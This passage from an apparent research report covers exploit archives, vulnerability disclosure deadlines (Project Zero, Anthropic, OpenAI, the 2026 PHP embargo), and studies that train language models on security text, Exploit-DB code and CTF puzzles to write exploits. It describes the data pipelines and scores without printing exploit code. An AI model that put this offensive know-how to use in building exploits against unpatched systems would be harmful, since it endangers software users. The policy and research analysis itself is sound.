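Robin The's thesis gives a far lower count for GitHub alone. Its 6,531 CVEs span nine years, yet they would be less than a tenth of the number of records from 2023 and 2024. The search would have missed exploits in repositories that never mention a CVE where it looked, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The thesis also cites a large measurement study that found no public PoC for most CVEs and found that many existing PoCs lack important details. A reasonable estimate is that at most about 15% of CVEs have exploit code in the main archives, and that a smaller share have code that works.

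Flaws with public code are disproportionately severe and open to attack over a network, according to the thesis. Cyentia reports that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a vulnerability if code for it had been published, and that flaws with a Metasploit module were much more likely to be attacked than flaws with only an Exploit-DB entry. This does not prove that publication causes attacks, because researchers and attackers tend to be interested in the same flaws. But a model trained on the archives would be exposed to more of the vulnerabilities that attackers use than one would expect from the 15% figure.

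### GitHub's rules and the problem of copies

In March 2021, while attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, a researcher named Jang posted a PoC on GitHub for some of the flaws involved. Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021) reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down and told Jang that it broke the site's acceptable use policies, and that security researchers accused GitHub of suppressing legitimate research because it affected a Microsoft product.

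GitHub published draft rules in April 2021 and, in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), gave the public until June 1 to comment. It announced the final version on June 4 in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The rules explicitly permit code that is useful for both defence and attack. They forbid using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by having victims' machines download malware from it. Users can appeal if GitHub restricts their code.

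GitHub's current policy allows it to restrict a particular copy of an exploit in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring visitors to log in. Full removal is a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible and are not intended to purge the content or its copies from the site permanently. A login requirement would also keep out web crawlers that collect training data without an account, but only from that copy and only while the restriction lasts.

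Existing copies would limit the effect of a stricter policy, because forks of a public repository remain after its owner deletes it. Exploit-DB moved from GitHub to GitLab in November 2022, but Ecosyste.ms lists 1,884 forks of the old repository. GitLab shows 72 forks of the new one, 20 of them private. Neither number includes copies saved elsewhere.

Whole archives can outlast the sites that published them. FullHunt's *0day.today Archive* recreates 0day.today, another site that grew out of milw0rm, and makes 39,408 items dated from 1996 to 2025 available to anyone. VulnCheck doubted in 2023 that the original had as many exploits as it advertised, unless the total included shellcode, the small programs that an exploit runs once it succeeds. The copy's total may also overstate the number of exploits.

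GitHub can do more about malware disguised as exploits. Peterson reports that GitHub removed almost every repository his team complained about, usually within a week. These removals protect people who would have run the code and incidentally leave a cleaner collection for AI developers. Neither kind of removal affects copies that developers downloaded before GitHub acted.

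## How disclosure norms decide what becomes public, and when

Nobody can reliably withdraw exploit code once it is in an archive, so the decision about when to publish it matters more. The person who found the vulnerability usually decides, guided by customs that researchers and software vendors have argued about since the 1980s. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Most governments leave the choice to the finder, but China's 2021 regulations on product vulnerabilities generally forbid publication before a fix.

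### From private mailing lists to 90 days

In the late 1980s, system administrators discussed flaws on private mailing lists, hoping that attackers would not learn about them. The secrecy made the lists attractive targets. Suelette Dreyfus's book *Underground* (1997) describes how hackers in Melbourne sought the archive of one list, Zardoz, because it described flaws that many system owners had not yet fixed.

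CERT/CC, the response centre that the US government funded at Carnegie Mellon University after a worm spread across the internet in 1988, also kept vulnerability reports confidential. It passed them to vendors and generally published an advisory only when a fix was ready. A vendor could therefore leave a flaw unfixed for as long as it liked without its customers knowing.

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq in November 1993 for people who had lost patience with this. Subscribers to the public mailing list posted flaws in detail, often with working code, whether or not the vendor had a fix. In July 2002 Len Rose and John Cartwright started Full Disclosure, a mailing list with much lighter moderation. Both archives are still online and are among the oldest large collections of exploit discussion that a web crawler can reach.

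In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it would publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had no fix, with exceptions for unusual cases. Vendors preferred to call such arrangements "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when Microsoft switched to "coordinated disclosure" because the old name implied that anyone who disclosed flaws differently was irresponsible.

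The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero has used since 2014. Project Zero's researchers look for flaws in widely used software, including that of Google's competitors. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained publicly that Google had put its rule ahead of users' safety. Google soon added a short grace period for vendors about to release a fix.

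In 2021 Project Zero changed the policy to "90+30". Vendors still had 90 days to produce a fix. If they met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install it. If they missed the deadline, the team published the details on day 90.

### What comes out at each step

| Step | Who learns about the flaw | What the public can see |
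|---|---|---|
| Private report | The vendor or maintainers | Usually nothing |
| Confirmation and repair | The developers, sometimes with outside experts | Nothing, unless they work on the fix in a public repository |
| Early warning | Selected distributors, hosting companies and security firms | At most, a notice that an important update is coming |
| Release | Everyone | The fixed software, an advisory and a CVE record |
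| Technical details | Everyone | The finder's explanation, often with a PoC |
| Follow-up | Everyone | Other people's analyses, exploits and tests for the flaw |

A vendor that publishes a fix but delays the explanation withholds only part of the information, because the fix shows what the developers changed.

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without an account. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the problem underlying one of them in 2024 while repairing something else, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the security team worked by consensus, so the repair stalled repeatedly over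 months. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

Others soon found the same problem. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use it to take control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, another security company, reported it on August 24. The foundation made the repair its top security priority.

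The embargo held for ten weeks. On October 20, the flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's programme for coordinating such cases, describes what followed. The maintainers announced the coming release and moved it up a day, and half an hour later Calif mistakenly posted a video of a proof of concept. The next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in confidence, published packages with the fix more than six hours before the agreed time.

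Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he shipped early because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working exploit in public. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) gives Lorenc's account some support. It reports that Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, though the attempt may not have worked. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

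Moussouris compares this with 2008, when Dan Kaminsky coordinated repairs to a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The vendors designed the patches to obscure the flaw, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about it. The secret lasted 13 days after the patches came out, until a security firm accidentally published the details. In the PHP case, Lorenc said his team needed only a researcher's remark about a coming PHP bug to find the flaws that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris also points out that every additional finder or partner makes a leak more likely.

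### Arguments for publishing at once and for waiting

The argument that attackers may already know about a weakness is older than computers. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith who had opened supposedly unpickable locks at London's Great Exhibition, defended discussing locks' weaknesses publicly in an 1853 treatise. He wrote that criminals already knew far more about lockpicking than honest people could teach them. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps lock owners from learning about the weaknesses.

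Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, made a different argument in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007). Flaws harm a software company's customers much more than they harm the company, so the company is tempted to treat them as a public relations problem. Schneier recalled that vendors ignored flaws reported privately and dismissed flaws announced without details as theoretical. They began to fix flaws promptly only once researchers published full details. He thought coordinated disclosure worked because the threat of full disclosure remained.

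Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the opposing case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Several worms had spread worldwide that year through flaws for which researchers had already published exploit code. Culp agreed that people needed to know about flaws and how to protect themselves, but argued that an administrator does not need to know how an attack works to install a patch, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one. He also argued that many administrators would not install patches in time, and that published code made their systems easier to attack.

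These arguments are mostly compatible, because Schneier wants to get vendors to write fixes and Culp wants to protect users until they install them. A deadline is an attempt to do both. Whoever sets one must judge how quickly vendors can work and how likely attackers are to find the flaw in the meantime. An embargo protects users well until the release if attackers seldom find the flaw, but if they often do, it mostly keeps potential victims from taking precautions.

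AI has given Hobbs's argument new supporters. Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led security for the Go programming language, used to tell new team members to treat vulnerability reports as special because reporters offered rare insight and kept it confidential. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that attackers can now ask a language model to find vulnerabilities instead of waiting for a public report. He thinks the hard part is now working out which of the model's findings are real, and that attackers probably have the same difficulty. This last point slightly weakens his argument. A confirmed report still saves an attacker from sorting through false leads, so keeping it private has some value.

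Another objection to embargoes is that they exhaust the maintainers who keep them. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) notes that maintainers working in secret cannot use their public code repository, normal automated tests or volunteer reviewers, and must remember who knows about which flaw. This was tolerable when a project received a few reports a year, but many volunteers now receive far more. Bressers praises curl, a widely used data transfer tool, for sending reports of low and medium severity straight to its public bug tracker. He admits that public, unfixed flaws will cause new problems and that his expectations are speculative.

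Defenders of embargoes have also become more vocal. In November 2026, some security companies published a blog post about a serious flaw about six hours before the vendor released its patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) accuses them of wanting to be first in the search results. Space Rogue, a veteran hacker, works for Semgrep, which had used the advance notice to add protections to its product and prepare warnings for customers. He concedes that vendors delay and that coordination often goes badly, but argues that embargoes depend on trust and that companies that break them for publicity put other people's customers at risk.

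### The dispute over attack tools

An attack tool can do more harm than a written description because its users do not need to understand the flaw. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses. They argued that administrators needed to see their own systems as an intruder would. Critics expected SATAN to show inexperienced attackers the same weaknesses, but the wave of break-ins they predicted did not happen.

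Later releases gave both sides better examples. In October 2010 Eric Butler published Firesheep, a browser add-on that let people take over the accounts of others on the same open wireless network. Experts had known about the weakness for years, and websites could have fixed it by encrypting all their traffic. Butler said he released the tool to make them do so. Within about five months, Facebook and Twitter had both added an option to encrypt entire sessions. Firesheep probably hastened this, although Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010.

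In 2011 Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, told Microsoft that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that someone who already controlled the machine could recover. Microsoft did not consider this a serious flaw, and Delpy released a tool called Mimikatz to demonstrate it. In 2013 Microsoft added a way to turn off the feature responsible. *He Perfected a Password-Hacking Tool—Then the Russians Came Calling*, Andy Greenberg's 2017 account in WIRED, describes how criminals and spies also used the tool, including the people behind that year's destructive NotPetya attack. Delpy's release pushed Microsoft to act, but attackers went on using his code for years because many organisations were slow to change their systems.

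In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, presented a survey of how common such reuse was. He compared 129 open-source attack tools with malware samples and published reports of attacks. Groups of every kind used the tools, from ordinary criminals to government hackers. They favoured ready-made components for hiding code in other programs and for controlling infected machines, and seldom used tools that required much understanding. This suggests that a tool's convenience affects how much harm it does. Making tools harder to use may have limited benefit, however, because a capable model could supply the understanding that the user lacks.

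The last two cases also had no quick patch, unlike the usual disclosure problem, because the flaw lay in how websites or Windows had been designed to work. Waiting 90 days would have achieved little without outside pressure. Releasing a tool for an ordinary bug is harder to justify when a patch is on the way.

### Evidence on patches and attacks

Schneier was right that disclosure makes vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws CERT/CC had not disclosed.

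Project Zero's disclosure deadline also seems to have sped up fixes. Ryan Schoen's *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022) found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Other things also changed during those years, such as how often vendors shipped updates, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop.

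Culp's worry about attacks also has support. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before anyone disclosed the flaw. They found 18 such flaws, which had been exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so attackers did sometimes already know. But after disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The early attackers had used the flaws sparingly against chosen targets, and disclosure let others use them too.

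In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to record attacks and found a similar pattern. Releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, while releasing one for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks at first. The spike makes sense if attackers learned of the flaw from the patch.

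*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that only about 4% of CVEs recorded from 2013 to 2019 had public exploit code within a year. When code did appear, it was usually within days of the record. Both results predate models that can write exploits, so they are weak evidence of how quickly private code appears today.

The most recent evidence comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, the group's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. That is still tiny compared with the more than 67,000 CVE records CISA had counted for the year by late September, although analysts see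 only some attacks.

Google's analysts attribute most of the increase in exploited flaws to n-days, and the monthly averages in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, by Mascellino (2026), support this. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, and zero-days from 8 to 11. That leaves roughly 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so n-days account for about 60% of the growth. Zero-days still rose by more than a third, with 22 in August alone, although the article calls their increase marginal.

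In one of the study's examples, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for managing remote access. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days. The analysts suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and to study patches, announcements and PoC code. They do not measure the effect of each source separately, so it is impossible to tell from their figures how much withholding the PoC would have helped.

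Together, the studies support telling the vendor first and setting a firm deadline. Disclosure has repeatedly drawn more attackers to a flaw, which is a good reason to have a fix ready, and vendors have produced fixes faster under pressure. The evidence for keeping details secret after a patch is weaker, especially now that a capable attacker can learn much from the patch itself.

### Shorter deadlines from Project Zero and Anthropic

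Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13, 2026 that Project Zero would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The 90-day period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Vendors no longer get a grace period or an extra 30 days after a fix.

One reason Silvanovich gives is that AI has made an attacker more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. AI has also made patches so easy to reverse engineer that the team now treats the delay between a patch and an exploit as roughly zero, and she thinks the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. She also cites the workload, since Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. The team used to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether one flaw was fixed, but a fixed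 number of days needs no negotiation, so software can apply the policy.

Project Zero phased in the change because vendors objected that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. It might also lead companies to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, or to give up on the deadline. Project Zero will still allow rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. A separate Google policy covers flaws already under attack.

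The new policy does not always bring details out sooner, because under the old one a vendor that fixed a flaw quickly also started the 30-day wait early. The table shows when details would come out under each policy, in days from the report, leaving aside exceptions.

| When the vendor fixes the flaw | 90+30 (2021) | Full 90 (now) | Full 60 (February 2027) | Full 30 (January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
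| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Not in time | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

At the 2021 average of 52 days, details would have come out on day 82 under the old policy. They now come out on day 90, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication or someone else reveals them first. Only the 30-day version is always at least as fast.

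Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. If a maintainer doesn't reply, the company will also try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Some serious flaws have already passed the old deadline without being published, and the affected maintainers will get another 30 days.

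Anthropic says that 90 days made sense when fixes took human effort and two people seldom found the same flaw. Models can now help write the fixes, and the company more often sees someone else find a flaw it has already reported. It recognises that shorter deadlines put pressure on maintainers, so it promises to include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many findings.

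After a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days, down from 45, before it shares full technical details, while Project Zero thinks such a wait no longer makes a meaningful difference. Google's example of attacks starting within four days supports Project Zero's view, at least for popular targets. The case for Anthropic's approach is that some attackers learn less from a patch than others. Someone without a strong model, or without the patience to check its results, may still need the technical details.

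Disclosure policies also treat severity differently. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because, Silvanovich argues, severity affects the damage an attacker can do but not the chance that one will find the flaw. Anthropic gives less serious flaws 15 extra days. Curl makes its less serious reports public immediately, to save its developers the trouble of secrecy. Each rule makes sense for the organization that wrote it, since Project Zero wants to automate its work, Anthropic wants the worst flaws fixed first, and curl has few developers.

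### OpenAI's five stages and Red Hat's emphasis on trust

OpenAI published a disclosure policy in June 2025, explaining in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that coordination would become necessary as AI grew more capable. Its newer proposal covers critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. The proposal draws on the PHP case, which OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes as two months of work by a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies.

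Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Affected organisations get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, while a hosting company tests a temporary protection.
3. The responders involve governments. In the PHP case these included CISA, two White House offices and international partners.
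4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

How early an organisation is told about a vulnerability depends on whom it protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation receives only the information its work requires, ranging from signs of an attack to look for in its records to a working proof-of-concept exploit. The maintainers make the final decision, and would reconsider the schedule after a leak or an attack, or if work on the fix stalled and increased the danger to users.

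OpenAI's reason for the early notices is that a patch for PHP is of little use until many other companies have adapted and installed it. The plan's weakness, as Moussouris describes, is that every organisation told early is another possible source of a leak, and OpenAI itself warns that even limited details can reveal a flaw. The company has not decided how long the embargo should last and is asking maintainers and operators for advice. It is also asking whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to.

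Red Hat, which would often be among those told about flaws early, published its own view on October 26. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that after a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm that it is real, judge its effects, develop a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves.

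Red Hat and OpenAI agree on most of this, since OpenAI's plan also relies on maintainers and private coordination. Red Hat's emphasis fits a company whose business includes testing patches before customers install them. But the point about trust is a difficulty for OpenAI's plan, because a distributor that knows from the plan's stages when to expect information can still act early if it believes attacks have begun, as Chainguard did.

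### What the deadlines mean for training data

For a developer gathering training data, these norms mostly impose a delay. Flaws that Project Zero reports normally become public within 90 days, and from 2028 the limit will be 30 days. This delay keeps only the newest reports out of a pretraining collection, and they will be available for the next one.

Shortening a deadline from 90 days to 30 therefore has little effect on the total, because it brings each report forward by 60 days but does not create new ones. The growing number of published flaws matters more, especially when the reports are as detailed as Project Zero's. The team says it holds its reports to high standards of clarity and makes sure others can reproduce the flaws, qualities that a collector of training data would also want.

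Metasploit's reviews already make working discussion public, and curl's change adds more of it. A public bug tracker shows the first report alongside the developers' questions, mistaken guesses and discussion of possible fixes. An embargo would have kept this exchange private at least until the release, and many projects never publish it. If other projects copy curl, models will have more examples of people working out whether a suspected flaw is real, though mostly for less serious flaws.

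Some information can stay private for longer. Anthropic will negotiate separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. A vendor of closed software can also fix a flaw its own staff found and say almost nothing about it. A deadline may make the finder's report public, but it does not require anyone to publish the failed attempts that came before it.

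## How archive material is turned into training data

AI developers can use published security material in three main ways. They can include it in pretraining data, fine-tune a model on finished exploits, or have the model practise on runnable copies of vulnerable software. Practising on runnable software has produced the clearest gains in hacking ability and needs the least exploit text.

### Security text from web crawls

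Concern about what models learn from web crawls predates ChatGPT. In *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, written for the security company NCC Group, Fernick (2021) noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and on pages that Reddit users had linked to. She asked what security information those pages contained and whether a model could use it to write exploits, perhaps even for zero-days, and concluded that nobody knew.

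The essay was theoretical, but one result she cited anticipates much of the later work. OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code from GitHub, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised this to 37.7%. Giving the improved model 100 attempts at each problem, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed automatic tests, produced a much larger gain, to 77.5%.

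*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much security text a web crawl contains. The team used a small model trained to recognise security pages to filter FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that covers 2013 to 2024 and holds about 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The filter picked out about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of FineWeb's tokens.

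The researchers then mixed in educational text so that the model would keep its general knowledge while training on security material. They removed near-duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens, and trained on a quarter of these, 11.7 billion, to limit the cost. The 11.7 billion tokens therefore include some general text and leave out most of what the filter found.

They also chose 28,637 documents by hand from public sources. More than half of this text is manuals for command-line tools, and about a quarter covers offensive skills, including penetration testers' write-ups, hacking tutorials and example payloads. Two AI models working together turned the hand-picked documents into about 266,000 conversations for post-training, each imitating an exchange between a security specialist and an assistant.

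Yu, Chiang and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro had already filtered FineWeb in a similar way in *PRIMUS* (2025). Their filter scored each page from 0 to 1, and they kept everything above 0.003 because fewer than half of the pages they sampled below that score were about security. This produced 15.3 billion tokens, but five sixths of them were duplicates, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl and a page that stays online for years can appear many times. When they trained on equal amounts of text with and without the duplicates, the model trained without them did clearly better.

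Trend Micro's hand-picked collection is very different from RedSage's. Short vulnerability entries make up 559,054 of the 674,848 items in Trend Micro's collection. The company's analysts compiled these entries and other threat reports from public databases, underground forums and honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks.

| | RedSage | Primus |
|---|---|---|
| Web text the filter kept | 89.8 billion tokens | 15.3 billion tokens |
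| After removing duplicates | 46.8 billion, including added general text | 2.57 billion |
| Web text used in training | 11.7 billion | 2.57 billion |
| Hand-picked collection | 28,637 documents | 674,848 items |
| Gain from web text alone | 1.85 percentage points | 11.53% |
| Gain from hand-picked text alone | 3.64 points | 2.10% |
| Gain from both | 3.75 points | 15.88% |

The two rows of gains are not comparable across teams, since RedSage's are differences in average accuracy and Primus's are relative increases in a combined score. Within each project, though, RedSage's gains came almost entirely from the hand-picked documents, with billions of tokens of web text adding only about a tenth of a point, while Primus gained most from web text. One likely reason is that RedSage's starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, already scored higher on security questions than the older Llama model from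 Meta that Yu and colleagues used, so it had less to learn from more web text. Short vulnerability entries may also be less useful for training than manuals and write-ups.

Both projects tested their models mostly with multiple-choice questions, plus some classification tasks, and neither measured hacking ability. The headline figures can be misleading. Primus's 15.88% gain is an increase from 2.29 to 2.66 in the sum of seven scores. About half of that increase came from predicting CVSS severity scores more accurately, and another quarter from better matching of CVE descriptions to weakness classes, both of which are tasks that NVD analysts do.

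On the offensive-skills questions in RedSage's own test, Qwen3-8B scored 88.23% before any security training and 88.72% after training on both the web text and the hand-picked documents. The model may have already learned most of the material in ordinary pretraining, or multiple-choice questions may be too easy to reveal what else it learned. Either way, the result offers little evidence that training on more public security text would make a modern model much better at attacking.

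### Fine-tuning on exploits

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the network equipment company Cisco tried a more direct approach in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*. They wanted a small model to write a PoC from the public information about a flaw. Their training data paired CVE descriptions, NVD labels and GitHub's security advisories with code from Exploit-DB as the target outputs.

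Exploit-DB has fewer of the fakes and empty placeholders that clutter GitHub, but its code still needed a lot of work. Many entries did not explain how to set up the target or how to tell whether the attack had succeeded. Others covered several flaws at once, or were videos and compressed files. The researchers cleaned the collection in five stages:

1. They discarded files that were not text, were very short or did not name a CVE, along with flaws that affect only Windows.
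2. A program searched the remaining files for typical signs of eight kinds of attack and dropped those with none.
3. A language model decided whether each file was specific enough to be useful, separated the code from the commentary and packaged it as a single script.
4. The researchers put everything into one format with the same kinds of labels.
5. Kimi K2.5, a much larger open-weight model, rewrote each exploit and wrote out the reasoning behind it.

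This left 4,503 CVEs, about 1.3% of the CVE list at the time. More than a third were memory errors or SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

Kimi wrote most of the text in the training examples. An average example contained 5,424 tokens of reasoning and 1,386 tokens of finished answer, so about 80% of what the smaller model learned to produce was Kimi's reasoning. Chen and colleagues told Kimi to treat the original exploit as guidance, since it might be wrong or incomplete. They report that this gave better examples than either using the original code unchanged or asking Kimi to write without it.

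The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the result and tested the model on 68 other known flaws. Of these, 46, including Log4Shell, allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run code on someone else's machine. The other 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to share.

Another AI model, GPT-5.2, compared each script with the human-written version from Exploit-DB and awarded up to 26 points across eight categories. The table gives the average scores for remote code execution.

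| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Maximum | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The right flaw, reached in the right way | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Reproducibility | Clear instructions and the same result each time | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| Safety | No destructive commands or needless side effects | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 |
| Proof of success | An automatic test of whether the attack worked | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
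| Logic | A clear and suitable approach | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Collateral damage | Safeguards against running on the wrong system | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Implementation | Few dependencies, checks and clean-up | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Documentation | Readable, explained code | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Total | | 26 | 6.58 | 9.38 |

The total score rose by 43%, but more than half of the increase came from the safety and reproducibility scores. A tidy, harmless script can earn points for both even if it attacks the wrong part of the program. The targeting score, which comes closest to measuring whether the attack would work, was still only about 1 out of 5 after training.

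Nobody ran the scripts, so there is no evidence that any of them worked. A judge that only reads code can assess whether it resembles a good exploit, but can miss small mistakes that would stop it from working. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can be biased and inconsistent, and they recommend that future studies rely mainly on running the code. They had already replaced OpenAI's o3 as the judge because it became inconsistent as they gave it more instructions.

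Training lowered the model's path traversal score from 13.53 to 10.18, with losses in targeting, safety, logic and proof of success. (The eight separate scores after training add up to 10.86, so the drop may have been a little smaller than reported.) The researchers suspect that path traversal depends on remembering a few simple patterns, whereas remote code execution requires longer reasoning, which Kimi's examples taught. In some badly configured training runs, the model memorised its examples too closely and instead improved at path traversal and got worse at remote code execution. The researchers' explanation is tentative because the test included only 22 path traversal flaws.

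Without this fine-tuning, Kimi itself scored 14.54 on remote code execution and o3 scored 16.96. Anyone who can use the teacher has little reason to train the student, except to have a small model that runs privately on their own equipment. Chen and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for the project. Scores also rose substantially when the researchers added NVD data to the prompt, then levelled off as they added advisories and related GitHub pages.

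### Practice on contest puzzles

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, each puzzle hides a flag, a piece of text that a player can obtain only by breaking the puzzle's security. A computer can check an answer by comparing it with the correct flag, so nobody has to judge the player's code. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that researchers who once used these puzzles only to test models now also use them for training. The survey describes a wider shift from having models imitate experts to rewarding them for their own successes, which lets them find undocumented strategies.

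Organisers usually shut down a contest's servers soon after it ends, so often only the write-ups remain. These can be valuable by themselves. He and colleagues list a system called Cipher, whose developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 write-ups and found that it matched a general model ten times as large. But a write-up normally records a neat solution and leaves out most of the commands, error messages and wrong turns along the way.

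For *Cyber-Zero*, researchers at Amazon used AI to fill in details missing from the write-ups. They collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 puzzles and had two copies of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 act out each solution. One copy played the contestant and saw only the puzzle. The other had the write-up and the flag, and played the computer by inventing a plausible response to each command. It could also give a small hint if the contestant was stuck.

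The researchers kept an attempt only if the contestant found the right flag, the record was in the right format, and another automated check found it consistent with the write-up. They then trained several models on 9,464 of these attempts. The largest Qwen3 model they used, with 32 billion parameters, solved 22.0% of 323 test puzzles before this training and 33.4% after it. The trained model solved 82.4% of the puzzles for high school students, 13.5% of the university-level puzzles and 17.5% of the professional ones.

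These trajectories include failed attempts, which Dahiya and colleagues consider especially scarce. However, no one attacked a running program to produce them. The failures consist of one model's mistakes and another model's predictions of how a computer would respond.

The same group then built a version with working puzzles, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They took 658 puzzles from pwn.college, a teaching archive developed at Arizona State University. An expert can take up to an hour to get one running, because old puzzles need particular versions of software and sometimes a server to connect to. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write the set-up files instead. In three trials, 650 of the 658 puzzles started properly and responded as expected each time.

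Solving the puzzles was harder than setting them up. The models that generated the training data solved only 274, and weaker models often got stuck. The researchers found write-ups for 150 of the puzzles and gave them to the models as hints, which raised success rates by up to 64% in relative terms. They deleted the write-ups from the saved records and checked a sample to confirm that the models had not simply copied the text. They also changed details such as file locations between attempts, so that a model trained on the records would have to learn the method.

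*CTF-Dojo* kept at most two successful attempts per puzzle, which left 486 trajectories. After training on these, the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 31.9% on the same three benchmarks, almost as high as *Cyber-Zero* had reached with nearly 20 times as many trajectories. A record of a real attempt appears to be far more useful for training than a simulated one. The comparison is imperfect because the projects drew on different puzzles and *CTF-Dojo* used an additional model to generate its data.

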